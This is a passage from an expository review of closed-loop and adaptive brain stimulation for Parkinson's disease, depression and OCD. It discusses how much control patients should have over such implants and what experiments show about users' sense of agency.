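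If she complains, the clinician can lower the upper limit to 1.9 mA. Her speech becomes clearer, but beta stays at 210 and the current at its limit until her next dose of levodopa takes effect. The recordings now make the device look badly tuned. Whether clearer speech is worth the extra stiffness depends on what she wants to do that day, which a beta threshold doesn't reflect.

One of Busch and colleagues' patients had a similar problem with walking. On adaptive stimulation, this patient's ratings of well-being and general movement improved. But the patient still had episodes of festination, in which steps become short and hurried, and eventually went back to constant stimulation. Constant stimulation had not cured the festination either, so adaptation can't be assumed to be the cause. The case shows that better average ratings may not matter much to someone whose worst symptom remains.

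Benjamin's account in Tomorrow Edition describes the opposite mismatch, in which beta was low while his symptoms were bad. For several weeks his current kept dropping to its lower limit, which suited sleep but not an active day. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech, froze more often and had a few falls. One person's account can't establish that the low current caused all of this, but the controller was clearly not responding to symptoms he could easily recognise. In a note to the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano replies that adaptive DBS can do more than detect beta.

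Benjamin corrected the mismatch by switching back to constant stimulation. He found this fairly easy but felt guilty, because his clinicians had spent so many hours tuning the controller. Other patients might tolerate a bad setting for longer out of similar guilt, or because they wrongly attribute a gradual decline to the disease.

### How much control patients should have

In Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 23 researchers discussed their ethical concerns about these devices. Nearly all of them worked on adaptive DBS trials, for Parkinson's disease and five other conditions. The table gives the share who raised each concern:

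| Concern | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 91% |
| Risks and safety | 83% |
| Informed consent and patients' understanding | 74% |
| Automatic adjustment and device programming | 65% |
| Patients' autonomy and control over stimulation | 57% |
| Selecting suitable patients | 39% |
| Care and device maintenance after a trial | 39% |
| Personality and identity | 30% |

The interviewers asked specifically about recording brain activity, storing it and adjusting stimulation automatically, so the order partly reflects their questions. The concern about automatic adjustment is closest to the cases above. Researchers worried that an unreliable biomarker would lead to too much or too little stimulation, and that patients might not notice the change. One asked how well validated a biomarker has to be before a device delivers therapy based on it.

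Researchers disagreed about how much control patients should have. Some thought the option to return to conventional stimulation largely answers the worry about autonomy. Others were wary of giving patients more control, mainly when electrodes are in the brain's reward system, where a patient might overuse stimulation. That risk is a good reason for caution in obsessive-compulsive disorder, but a much weaker one when someone with Parkinson's wants slightly more current for a walk. Some researchers also wanted limits on clinicians, who might one day be able to change a patient's stimulation remotely.

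Muñoz and colleagues recommend balancing control between patient and clinician according to the patient's preferences and the part of the brain involved. They suggest that the two discuss, before treatment starts, when each should be able to intervene. They also cite a 2016 study in which most patients with conventional DBS preferred their clinicians to have primary control of the settings. In *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who had declined to join adaptive DBS trials and found that their main reasons were practical, so automation does not seem to be what deters most people.

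This supports the best argument for automation, that it frees patients from managing their stimulators. Practical Neurology's *FDA Approves Deep Brain Stimulation Systems for Parkinson Disease* (2025) lists less need for manual intervention among the benefits. Without automation, a patient whose medication wears off several times a day would have to keep adjusting the current or accept a compromise setting, and could not adjust it while asleep. Automatic changes also avoid the wait for a clinic appointment. A person can reasonably hand over this work, much as a cursor user may be glad not to control every movement of a robotic arm.

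But the argument holds only if the controller is well tuned, which also takes work. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe a shift from repeated manual adjustment to ongoing supervision of the signal and the thresholds. If a specialist has to provide that supervision, a patient may have fewer settings to think about each day but depend more on the clinic.

Patients could have both automation and some control. Benjamin wants to change the controller's settings within bounds. In one of Busch and colleagues' patients, tremor kept returning when the current was at its lower limit of 2.2 mA, and the clinicians fixed this by raising the limit to 2.4 mA. A patient could make a change like that at home if the clinician had approved the range beforehand. A researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues suggested that the device could alert patients before reducing stimulation so that they could refuse.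 Frequent alerts would bring back the burden that automation is supposed to remove, so they might be better reserved for unusual events, such as several hours at the lower limit during the day.

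## Closed-loop stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder

A Parkinson's patient with a badly set stimulator can usually still judge that he is walking worse than he wants to. A psychiatric patient's judgement of her stimulator is less independent of the device, which acts on her mood, anxiety or urge to repeat a ritual. These influence which plans she forms and whether they seem worth carrying out. If she later says she is happy with the device, the stimulation may have helped produce her approval.

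Closed-loop stimulation can change decisions as well as symptoms. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes an experiment in which nine people with Parkinson's disease played a card game involving risk. The device stimulated for one second whenever a slow rhythm called theta rose well above its resting level in the subthalamic nucleus. The players were more risk-averse with stimulation than without it. Such caution might help a compulsive gambler but hinder someone who already finds every decision hard, and a theta threshold doesn't distinguish between them.

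### A detector built for one woman

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had begun in childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped her. The team, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), first spent ten days looking for a signal. Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in five regions on both sides of her brain, and she rated her symptoms 335 times. An algorithm sorted the ratings into high and low severity. To make her mood vary enough, the researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media.

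They then compared 35 recordings, each 15 minutes long, with her ratings. Gamma activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished the two states with an average accuracy of 77%.

The team also had to decide where to stimulate. According to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), stimulating some sites reduced her anxiety, while stimulating others raised her energy or restored pleasure. Choosing a site therefore partly meant choosing an objective. The researchers chose the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward pathway, because stimulation there improved her symptoms most consistently. She found stimulation there pleasurable and energising.

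Her permanent implant was NeuroPace's RNS System, a device approved for epilepsy. When gamma activity in the amygdala crossed a fixed threshold, the implant delivered six seconds of stimulation at 1 mA. Scangos and colleagues made the bursts too weak for her to feel so that they would not interrupt her day.

The detector fired 468 times a day on average. Stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep, so the researchers set a limit of 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total. The count restarted at 7:00, and she reached the limit on 81% of days, at 19:40 on average. On those days she received the same total dose however she felt, and the biomarker determined only when the bursts came and how early she reached the limit.

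Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The researchers put the one-year remission rate under usual treatment at about 3.5% for patients as ill as she was. But this is one case, and her clinicians sometimes knew what stimulation she was getting. It is also unclear how much the closed loop contributed, which researchers could test by comparing it with 300 bursts a day at fixed times in the same place.

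### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Constant stimulation had done poorly in controlled trials for depression, which is one reason the UCSF group tried a more personalised approach. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise the two largest trials in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, which had 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. In the other, which had 90, the figures were 20% and 17%, and the organisers stopped the trial halfway because success looked unlikely.

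The closed-loop trials are still small. UCSF's depression trial, PReSiDio, plans to enroll 12 participants, according to Power's *Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, and DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* lists it as still recruiting. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) shows electrode sites for five patients who had been through the mapping stage. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* announces a similar feasibility study. The 2026 review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* still relies on the single patient from 2021 for evidence that the treatment works in depression.

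Other teams track different signals. In a trial of constant stimulation with 26 patients, theta activity in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis correlated with depression and anxiety. Neuroscience News reports that 13 of the patients improved and nine of those had almost complete remission, though all the patients knew they were receiving treatment. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes three patients in whom more high-frequency activity in prefrontal regions accompanied less depression, whereas in the UCSF patient's amygdala it accompanied more. These findings are compatible because they come from different regions, but they leave manufacturers with no general measure of mood to build into a device.

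For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), constant stimulation is better established. The FDA has allowed it since 2009 under a humanitarian exemption, according to *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*. In *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, 22 of 30 patients had responded at their last assessment, at least three years after surgery.

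Closed-loop work on OCD is at an earlier stage. In an ongoing trial, surgeons placed up to 15 temporary electrodes in each of 12 patients. In the first four, stimulation could relieve symptoms quickly, but the best site differed from person to person. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* identifies a candidate biomarker, activity at 4 to 12 Hz in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, which rises with anxiety and compulsion. In preliminary tests, using such features to trigger stimulation reduced symptoms and kept stimulation time low.

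Eight of the 22 long-term responders had not yet responded after a year. A method that selects sites by their immediate effect could therefore miss a site that does little in the first ten minutes but eventually works.

An anxiety signal can also be a poor guide to what an OCD patient is trying to do. In exposure therapy, she deliberately faces something she fears without performing her ritual. The biomarker reportedly falls during this therapy, but a session may well begin with a rise in anxiety that she has chosen to bear. A device that stimulated at that moment would relieve anxiety she was trying to learn to tolerate.

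### Grief that looks like relapse

Suppose a woman with an implant like the UCSF patient's has been well for a year when her father dies. The short depression scale used in the study covers sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and energy. In the weeks after the funeral, she would probably score badly on most of these.

Her detector learned from labels that recorded how bad she felt but not why. If she was asked to recall painful events during its training, as the UCSF patient may have been, some of the "high severity" examples could have been ordinary sadness about those events. The detector would probably fire more often during grief, although grief might produce different activity in the amygdala.

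With the UCSF settings, 300 bursts between 7:00 and 19:40 is about one every two and a half minutes. If grief doubled that rate, she would reach the limit at about 13:20. Her daily dose would stay the same, but she would have no stimulation for the rest of the day. A clinician who saw only the counts might conclude that she was relapsing and raise the limit to 600, which would double the dose.

More stimulation might not help. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports preliminary findings that stimulation at sites connected to a "depression circuit" improved mood in patients who were very depressed beforehand, but was associated with new depression in patients who had not been depressed. The findings compare different people, so they can't predict how one woman would respond as her condition changed, but they are a reason not to assume that more stimulation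 is better when she is grieving but not ill.

A controller that minimises severity has no reason to treat grief and relapse differently. One alternative is to count only the distress that exceeds what she is willing to accept in her circumstances:

$$c = \sum_t \max(0,\; s_t - a_t)$$

Here *s* is the estimated severity on day *t* and *a* is the level she accepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, she might set *a* at 20 in ordinary times and at 70 for the month after a close relative's death. The penalty for a severity of 65 would then be 45 in an ordinary week and 0 during that month. A brain signal can help to estimate the severity, but it can't show what level she accepts.

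The higher setting could hide a real relapse, since a death can also trigger depression. She would need exceptions for signs such as suicidal thoughts, not eating, or no easing at all after six weeks. People notice these signs over days, but a detector that measures two seconds of amygdala activity would miss them. It would also be hard to train the detector to distinguish grief from relapse using her own data, because ten days of recording are unlikely to include a bereavement.

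She should choose *a* herself, and her clinician should set the exceptions that concern her safety. The clinician knows more about the risk of relapse, but how much to grieve for her father isn't a medical question. She might want less help than the detector would give, or more to get through the funeral.

### Judging a treatment from the inside

The UCSF patient is clearly glad to have her device. BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* quotes her as saying that her suicidal thoughts disappeared and that "my lens of the world changed". She describes returning to "my best self".

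This supports the view that relieving an illness restores agency. Severe depression can stop people from making plans or acting on them, so the device acts on a will that the illness has already impaired. Her later approval also matches what she wanted before any stimulation, since she volunteered for two brain operations to get better.

Approval alone is weaker evidence, as a hypothetical case shows. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a depressed woman, patient X, who agrees to an implant that learns by itself how to stabilise her mood. It is supposed to act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After some months, it detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.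 If asked while she felt this way whether she liked the device, she might well say yes and mean it.

Asking her with the device switched off doesn't settle the matter, because depression could also bias her answer by making her too hopeless to want any treatment. Her answer would be more convincing if it were the same before surgery, during treatment and during a period of reduced stimulation. Trials with blinded periods could collect these answers with little extra effort. If her answers conflict, it matters what reasons she gives and whether she can still see what might be wrong with the treatment.

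The same difficulty affects how some clinicians tune stimulators. Lampert and colleagues note that the field has no standard objective function, so some systems let patients compare each setting with the previous one, like "trying on glasses". But unlike glasses, a mood setting might change the patient's standard of comparison by making her feel better about everything, including the setting.

### Out of the loop, or in partnership with it

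In *Staying in the Loop* (2017), Goering, Klein and colleagues warned that a self-adjusting device may take the person "out of the loop" in areas where conscious control, or at least the appearance of it, is a hallmark of agency. They were especially concerned about psychiatry. Drawing on reports from people with earlier, constant stimulators for depression and OCD, they proposed extending the idea of relational agency to neural devices. On this view, people usually form and carry out intentions with help from others, and an implant could help too.

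Some people with stimulators for depression or OCD could not tell whether an action was their own or a side effect of the device. In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) suggests that it is more useful to ask how such a person manages the relationship with the device than whether the device has given the person agency or taken it away. Brown also argues that each part of a closed-loop system, from the recording to the trigger, reflects the assumptions of the people and institutions behind it.

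This account fits the UCSF patient better than the idea of a machine overruling her. But a human helper can notice that she wants to be left alone with her sadness, and she can argue with him. She can't feel her implant's bursts or observe the signal that triggers them. To be a partner in Goering and colleagues' sense, the implant would need some way to take account of what she wants, and a threshold on gamma activity doesn't provide one.

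With constant stimulation, clinicians must find the settings by trial and error. Tesink and colleagues describe this as a drawback, citing a 2016 article by Klein and others on attitudes to closed-loop control. But closed-loop stimulation also has to be tuned, as it does in Parkinson's disease. The UCSF team spent the first two and a half months after implantation adjusting the detector before turning on the treatment.

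### Could an implant violate its user's rights?

Tesink and colleagues ask whether a device like patient X's could infringe her mental rights, the moral or legal rights that protect a person's mind from interference. Only a moral agent can violate someone's rights, so lightning that triggers a seizure does not. Their answer therefore depends on whether the device is a moral agent and whether it is a separate agent from her.

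Some accounts of moral agency require consciousness or moral reasoning, and the implant probably has neither. Tesink and colleagues assume a weaker, functional account, which they acknowledge is contested. Under this account, a system is a moral agent if it acts without outside control, responds to its surroundings and adapts. On their view, a device could also infringe a right without being to blame for it.

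They then describe three possible relationships between patient X and her implant. If they are two agents, the implant can infringe her rights much as another person could. Her consent to adaptive treatment doesn't cover everything the implant might do, just as consent to the removal of an ovarian cyst doesn't let a surgeon add a second procedure that seems worthwhile during the operation. If the implant has become part of her own agency, the euphoria is more like a memory that comes to mind uninvited, and she has nobody else to hold a right against. If the relationship is a hybrid of the two, whether the implant infringed her rights depends on whether she and the implant were acting together at that moment, which may be very hard to determine.

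If the second possibility is right, the more deeply a device shapes her motives, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her, and the less her rights protect her from it. Tesink and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that other safeguards may have to protect her instead.

It may be simpler to hold people responsible for the range of things a device can do. Tesink and colleagues reply that designers and doctors lose control as an algorithm learns, and that patient X's doctor may not know what the algorithm has done until afterwards. They do lose control of individual decisions, but a manufacturer can still fix the permitted sites and the maximum current. The UCSF implant could not have done what patient X's does, because clinicians had set its threshold, site and dose.

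A list of permitted circuits would not be enough either. The UCSF patient's treatment already acts on the reward pathway, and she found it pleasurable. Her case differs from patient X's in its effects, so consent should cover those too, allowing more energy and interest, for example, but not recklessness.

### Advance instructions, vetoes and outside review

A patient could write down in advance how she wants her device to behave. The woman whose father died might have left these instructions: "If someone close to me dies, keep my usual settings for a month and don't raise the limit. Call my sister. Ignore all this if I talk about suicide." That would be better than switching the device off, which would remove a treatment that may be keeping her well.

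The device can't detect that her father has died, so someone has to enter this into the device or tell her clinician. It is also unclear whether she should write the instructions before or after surgery. Before surgery, she may not remember what it is like to be well, and afterwards she writes under the influence of stimulation. She could write them before treatment and revise them a few months later, and her clinician could discuss any large changes with her. Even then, the instructions should be a default that she can change, because people are often wrong about how they will grieve.

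The patient can't veto each burst, because there are 300 a day and she can't feel them. She could have a switch that pauses the whole treatment, but as Tesink and colleagues point out, a patient who can turn a device off may not know what it has decided or what will follow. A log would help a little, because if it showed that the limit now came at 13:20 instead of 19:40, she would at least know that something had changed.

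The veto also depends on the mood that the device controls. A euphoric patient does not want to press the switch, while a hopeless one may press it because nothing seems worth treating. Lampert and colleagues recommend a fallback mode, a predefined safe state in case of malfunction. A pause could likewise switch the device to a fixed, modest dose and notify the clinician. The patient could then refuse the adaptive part at any time without suddenly losing all treatment. She should also be able to stop completely, after a conversation if possible.

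Family and clinicians have the advantage that the stimulation doesn't affect their moods. A sister might notice patient X's impulsive spending before anyone looked at the patient's data. But relatives have their own preferences. Brown quotes the wife of a man who became livelier after stimulation for Parkinson's disease: "I prefer him as he was before, always nice and quiet". If she had decided his settings, they would have served her wishes at his expense.

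Clinicians can be misled in a different way, because patient X's depression score would improve while she became reckless. A review should therefore cover her behavior as well as her score, and compare that behavior with what she said she wanted. Relatives could be allowed to request a review but not to change the settings. A meeting every three months would come too late for a sudden change like patient X's, so the device should also have a fixed limit on how far it can depart from the agreed treatment before a person reviews the change.

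## What experiments and interviews show about users' sense of agency

Vetoes, ratings and recalibration menus rely on the user to notice when a device has done something he didn't intend. Researchers have tested how well people notice by secretly changing what a device does and asking whether they felt in control. They have also interviewed people with implants about how much control they feel they have and how much they want. Most of the devices in these studies did not adapt to their users during use, so the results are only indirect evidence about adaptive decoders.

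### Reversing a paralysed man's hand

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied a man with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs) from a spinal cord injury. He had used an implant in the hand area of his motor cortex for two years. A decoder identified which of four movements he was attempting: opening the hand, closing it, straightening the thumb or bending it. Electrodes around his forearm then stimulated the muscles to make his own hand perform the movement.

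In some trials the system produced the opposite movement, such as closing the participant's hand when he had tried to open it. He watched a virtual hand on a screen that covered his real one, and the researchers varied what he saw and what he felt separately. His sensation was limited, but he could tell which movement the stimulation had produced. After each of more than 840 trials, he said whether he had been in control of the movement and rated his confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

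| What he saw | What he felt | Answered "yes" | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct movement | No information | 93.8% | 71 |
| Opposite movement | No information | 5.2% | 73 |
| No information | Correct movement | 97.5% | 74 |
| No information | Opposite movement | 8.8% | 65 |
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite | Correct | 68.9% | 59 |
| Correct | Opposite | 52.2% | 55 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% | 72 |

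He was hard to fool. A measure from signal detection theory, *d′*, expresses how well a person's answers separate two kinds of trial:

$$d' = z(\text{yes rate, correct movement}) - z(\text{yes rate, opposite movement})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of zero would mean his answers had nothing to do with what the system did. His score is 3.2 when he could only see the movement and 3.3 when he could only feel it. The same calculation gives scores between 1.4 and 1.8 for the novices who steered a cursor in Evans and colleagues' experiment. Long practice and a more accurate decoder probably helped him. But a hand that closes when it should open is a blatant error, and he wasn't tested on subtler ones, such as a hand that closes a little too early.

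When sight and feeling disagreed, he relied somewhat more on feeling. Evans and colleagues had concluded that vision dominates, but their participants received only visual feedback. People who control a cursor with an implant usually receive only visual feedback too, so they lack the cue this man relied on more.

The yes-or-no question also gave him no way to answer "I started it, but it did the wrong thing". His hand moved only after the decoder had detected an attempt, so even in the reversed trials he determined when it moved. He also knew which movement he had been cued to make, so he could have answered by comparing the result with the instruction, without relying on any feeling of control.

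To look for something beyond that comparison, Serino and colleagues combined his answer and his confidence into one score, removed the effects of the feedback and the type of movement, and tested whether activity in his motor cortex could predict what was left. It could, but it explained at most 3% of the variation.

### When the movement changes the signal

The stimulated movement also affected the signal the decoder read. Over a four-second window, the decoder's output for the movement he was attempting was about 1.2 standard deviations higher when he felt that movement than when he felt its opposite. After a reversed movement, the output for the movement he had not attempted rose. His motor cortex activity then resembled the movement his hand had made more than the one he had intended.

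Serino and colleagues reasonably take this as an argument for giving users something to feel, because feeling a correct movement strengthens the neural evidence that the user intended it. But if a decoder keeps reading during a wrong movement, the same effect could make the brain's response look like confirmation that the user wanted that movement. Software that retrained on those seconds would learn the error. What the man saw had no significant effect of this kind, so cursor decoders may be less prone to this problem.

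The researchers also suggest that feeling in control improves decoding. The decoder's output was stronger on trials in which he answered yes, even among trials with the same conflicting feedback, though this difference was significant in only one of the two conflicting conditions. A clear attempt might also explain the link, by producing both a strong signal and a feeling of control.

### A difference that begins before the movement

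In the conflicting trials, the type of feedback barely predicted his answers, so other factors may have influenced them. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 210 of these trials in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*. Electrical activity in his motor cortex rose and fell about eight times a second. Its phase, or position in this cycle, about a quarter of a second before his hand moved helped predict whether he would say yes. The strength of the rhythm made no significant difference.

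Bertoni and colleagues propose that motor areas use this rhythm to send sensory areas a prediction of the coming movement, which would fit the comparator account. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. To test the link directly, someone would have to shift the rhythm and see whether people's answers changed.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 30 healthy volunteers, who imagined squeezing their right hand while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A virtual hand on a screen then closed, and the volunteers rated their sense of agency from 1 to 9. In two thirds of the trials, the volunteers' brain activity did not control the hand. The researchers used a real decoder in the other third to keep the volunteers convinced that they were in control.

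None of the sham trials gave the volunteer real control, but the ratings still varied with the state of the volunteer's brain before the hand moved. A single high rating is therefore poor evidence that the device followed the user. Even an average could mislead if one decoder happened to act more often when people were inclined to feel in control.

### Judging time instead of control

Because people can reason their way to an answer when asked about control, researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. If someone presses a button on purpose and a tone follows, the press and the tone tend to seem closer together in time than they were. Researchers have often treated the size of this effect as a sign of the sense of agency.

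Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, applied the idea to the man with the muscle stimulator. He watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds, closed his hand whenever he felt like it, and afterwards reported where the clock hand had been when he intended to move, when he moved or when a tone sounded. Because his injury blocks signals from his brain to his hand, the researchers could make his hand close without any intention, or detect his intention and leave the hand still.

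When the participant intended to close his hand and the stimulator then closed it, he reported the intention at 597 milliseconds before the actual movement and the movement itself at 526 milliseconds before. When the stimulator closed his hand without an intention, he reported the movement later, at 355 milliseconds before it happened. When he intended to move but the stimulator stayed off, he reported the intention earlier, at 796 milliseconds before his hand would have closed. An intention and the movement it caused therefore seemed closer together in time than the times he reported for each alone.

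He reported even the tone about half a second early, so his reports are useful for comparing conditions but not for establishing when he decided. This error also complicates the comparison with the decoder's output, which began to distinguish intended from unintended movements 1,100 milliseconds before his hand closed, well before the time he gave for his intention to move. The system in this experiment waited for a much stronger signal, but a device that acted on the earliest sign might have moved his hand before he was aware of having decided.

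### A device that taps first

Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024), in *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, built a device that detects the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can begin up to two seconds before a voluntary movement. Participants waited two or three seconds, then tapped a touchscreen when they felt the urge. Whenever a classifier detected this potential in the scalp recording, a stimulator on the forearm moved the participant's ring finger for them.

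The analysis covered ten healthy people. Each did 75 taps unaided, 75 in which the stimulator moved the finger at arbitrary times, and 75 in which the readiness detector triggered the stimulator. After each block, they rated their feeling of control over the movements on a seven-point scale. Compared with unaided taps, ratings were 4.8 points lower with arbitrary stimulation and 3.1 points lower with the detector. Responding to readiness therefore preserved some of the feeling of control that was lost with arbitrary stimulation, but less than half of it.

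Participants also judged the delay between each tap and a tone, which averaged 350 milliseconds. They underestimated it by 161 milliseconds after unaided taps, 162 with the detector and 135 when the stimulator moved them arbitrarily, and the differences were not significant. The time measure therefore failed to detect a large difference that was clear from participants' answers to one simple question. Gehrke and colleagues cite earlier work in which people compressed the interval even when they watched a replay of their own past actions. The compression may reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who caused the first. The binding between intention and movement in the tetraplegic man concerns a different interval, so these results don't refute it. However, Bertoni and colleagues, who use that binding as a sign of agency, say that it needs more validation.

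In interviews afterwards, one participant called the assisted tap "more of a collective movement", and another said the stimulation "supported my strength". Others disliked the stimulation even when it matched their intention, and one of them felt "excluded from the decision to tap". Participants' estimates of how often the stimulation matched their intention ranged from three or four taps to 40% of taps.

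False alarms may explain part of this. The researchers set the detector to a false-positive rate of 15%, and it checked for readiness ten times a second. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two seconds would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. Consecutive checks share most of their data, so the real figure must have been lower, but a modest error rate per check can still produce many unwanted taps. The researchers didn't ask after each tap whether it was intended, so the number of unwanted taps is unknown.

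Timing may explain another part. Gehrke and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people could cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it started. In a reaction-time task, stimulation preserved the sense of agency best when it came about 80 milliseconds before the person's own movement. But the readiness classifier was trained on the whole second before each tap. It could therefore move the finger while the participant could still change his mind, which would make the complaint about being excluded from the decision literally true.

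The rating has its own weaknesses. It covered a whole block, including taps that participants made themselves because the detector had missed their intention. The block with the detector always came last, after participants had felt the stimulator move them against their will.

### Confidence and estrangement

An implant that only makes predictions can still change a person's sense of control. In 2019, Frederic Gilbert and others published interviews with six people who had a seizure-prediction implant. According to the summary by Merner, Frazier and colleagues in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), the technology made some patients feel more in control and others less. Both reactions make sense, because a reliable forecast helps someone decide whether it is safe to go swimming, but it also means consulting a device about something they used to judge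 for themselves. Six people are too few to show which reaction is more common.

In an earlier and better-known study, *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery. Their stimulators were not adaptive. Eight of the 17 described at least occasional self-estrangement, a feeling of no longer being the person they had been.

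Gilbert and colleagues distinguish two forms of estrangement. In deteriorative estrangement, the person loses control. One woman became impulsive, developed mania and attempted suicide, and she said of the implant, "I wish I could pull it out!" In restorative estrangement, which was more common, the person regains abilities but misjudges them or changes in some other unwanted way. Another woman, who felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair.

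People who accept the device as part of themselves can still feel a loss of self. One man said "I charged myself up this morning", as though he and the implant were one, but he also had bouts of uncontrollable emotion in which he felt he had lost his "true self".

The researchers report a strong link between estrangement and how patients had felt about their illness before the operation. The four who said Parkinson's had not intruded on their lives did not feel estranged afterwards, while eight of the other 13 did. (The remaining five gave unclear answers.) The link is weaker than it sounds, because if eight of the 17 had become estranged at random, all four would have been unaffected about one time in 19. Patients also described their earlier feelings after the operation, so estrangement may have affected how they remembered them.

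The interviews also do not show that stimulation caused the changes. Surgery, disease progression and new doses of medication can all alter someone's behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues note that almost 17% of people who take dopamine agonists, a class of Parkinson's drugs, develop problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping. They explicitly decline to blame DBS alone.

One patient set off on foot to join her husband, a journey that would have taken days. She knew why she was acting strangely because her clinicians had turned up the stimulation that day. "I knew it was fixable," she said, whereas drugs "creep up on you". An adaptive stimulator could deprive a patient of that clue, because no single adjustment stands out as the likely cause if the current changes many times a day or drifts over weeks.

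### How much control patients want

Merner and colleagues followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before DBS surgery until six months afterward, when 45 remained in the study. Their stimulators didn't adapt either. Patients could switch them on and off, but the clinic chose the settings. At each interview, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they felt they had over their lives and how much control they wanted over the settings.

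Patients felt more in control of their lives, as the researchers had expected, but their wish to control the stimulator fell instead of rising. Among the 39 patients with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting full control dropped from 49% to 31%, while the share who gave reasons for wanting none rose from 54% to 77%. Many gave reasons for both. Before surgery, some wanted to adjust the current as their symptoms fluctuated or to avoid trips to the clinic. Those who wanted no control mentioned trust in the team, satisfaction with the results and fear of harming themselves.

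Patients whose sense of control rose more tended to come to want less control of the device, but the correlation was only −0.31, so either change accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Improvement in movement symptoms explained neither change.

This is good evidence that people can gain control of their lives by giving up control of a device. It doesn't show that they would give it up as readily to an algorithm, because these patients had handed the settings to someone they could talk to. One patient, explaining why his input mattered, said of the programmer, "She knows the technology, but she doesn't know how I feel." The study also doesn't show what patients want when the settings are wrong and the clinic is slow to respond.

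### Four dimensions of agency

The experiments and interviews use the word "control" for quite different things. Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, try to put these in order. They define agency as the capacity to enact one's intentions on the world, and they separate it from the experience of doing so. Their "Agency Map" has four dimensions, each with an ability that a neural device can strengthen or weaken. The findings above fit it roughly as follows:

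| Dimension | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Controlling one's actions intentionally | The tetraplegic man recognises that his hand has done the opposite of what he attempted |
| Privacy | Negotiating others' access to one's body, information and decisions | DBS patients decide how far to leave the settings to the clinic |
| Authenticity | Keeping a continuous sense of self through change | Eight of 17 DBS patients feel estranged from themselves |
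| Trust | Relying on one's own senses and judgement | A DBS patient overestimates her strength and injures her back |

Schönau and colleagues discuss trust mainly in connection with artificial sensation. A user might feel a gentle handshake through a robotic arm while the other person cries out in pain, and no longer know which of her senses to believe. Walton (2021) argues in *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients* for applying the dimension of trust to people with DBS as well. The case of the woman with the pool table supports this, and it shows that a device can also give someone too much trust in herself.

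The map is most useful when a person gains in one dimension of agency and loses in another. The man who "charged" himself said that DBS had partly restored his autonomy, but he also felt he had lost his true self. A single agency score might show no change in his experience.

The map includes no method for measuring any of the four, and Schönau and colleagues illustrate it with three invented patients. Deciding where real testimony fits on the map also takes judgement. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence from help while the interviewer means self-determination. It also mentions two philosophers who discussed the same case, one in terms of autonomy and the other in terms of authenticity. An interviewer could avoid some of this confusion by asking about particular events, such as the last time the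 device did something unwanted.

### Feeling agency over what a machine did

The tetraplegic man reported a sense of agency in every trial in which he both saw and felt the correct movement. He chose when to move and picked one of four options, a choice that carries two bits of information. The stimulation system determined the rest, including which muscles contracted and how strongly. His feeling of agency was still well founded, because a different attempt would have produced a different movement, and people with intact bodies don't consciously choose their muscle contractions either.

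The volunteers in the sham trials could have much the same experience of control without controlling the hand. They imagined a squeeze, a hand closed, and they had no reason to doubt that one had caused the other. It was apparently enough for their sense of agency that the expected event followed the intention.

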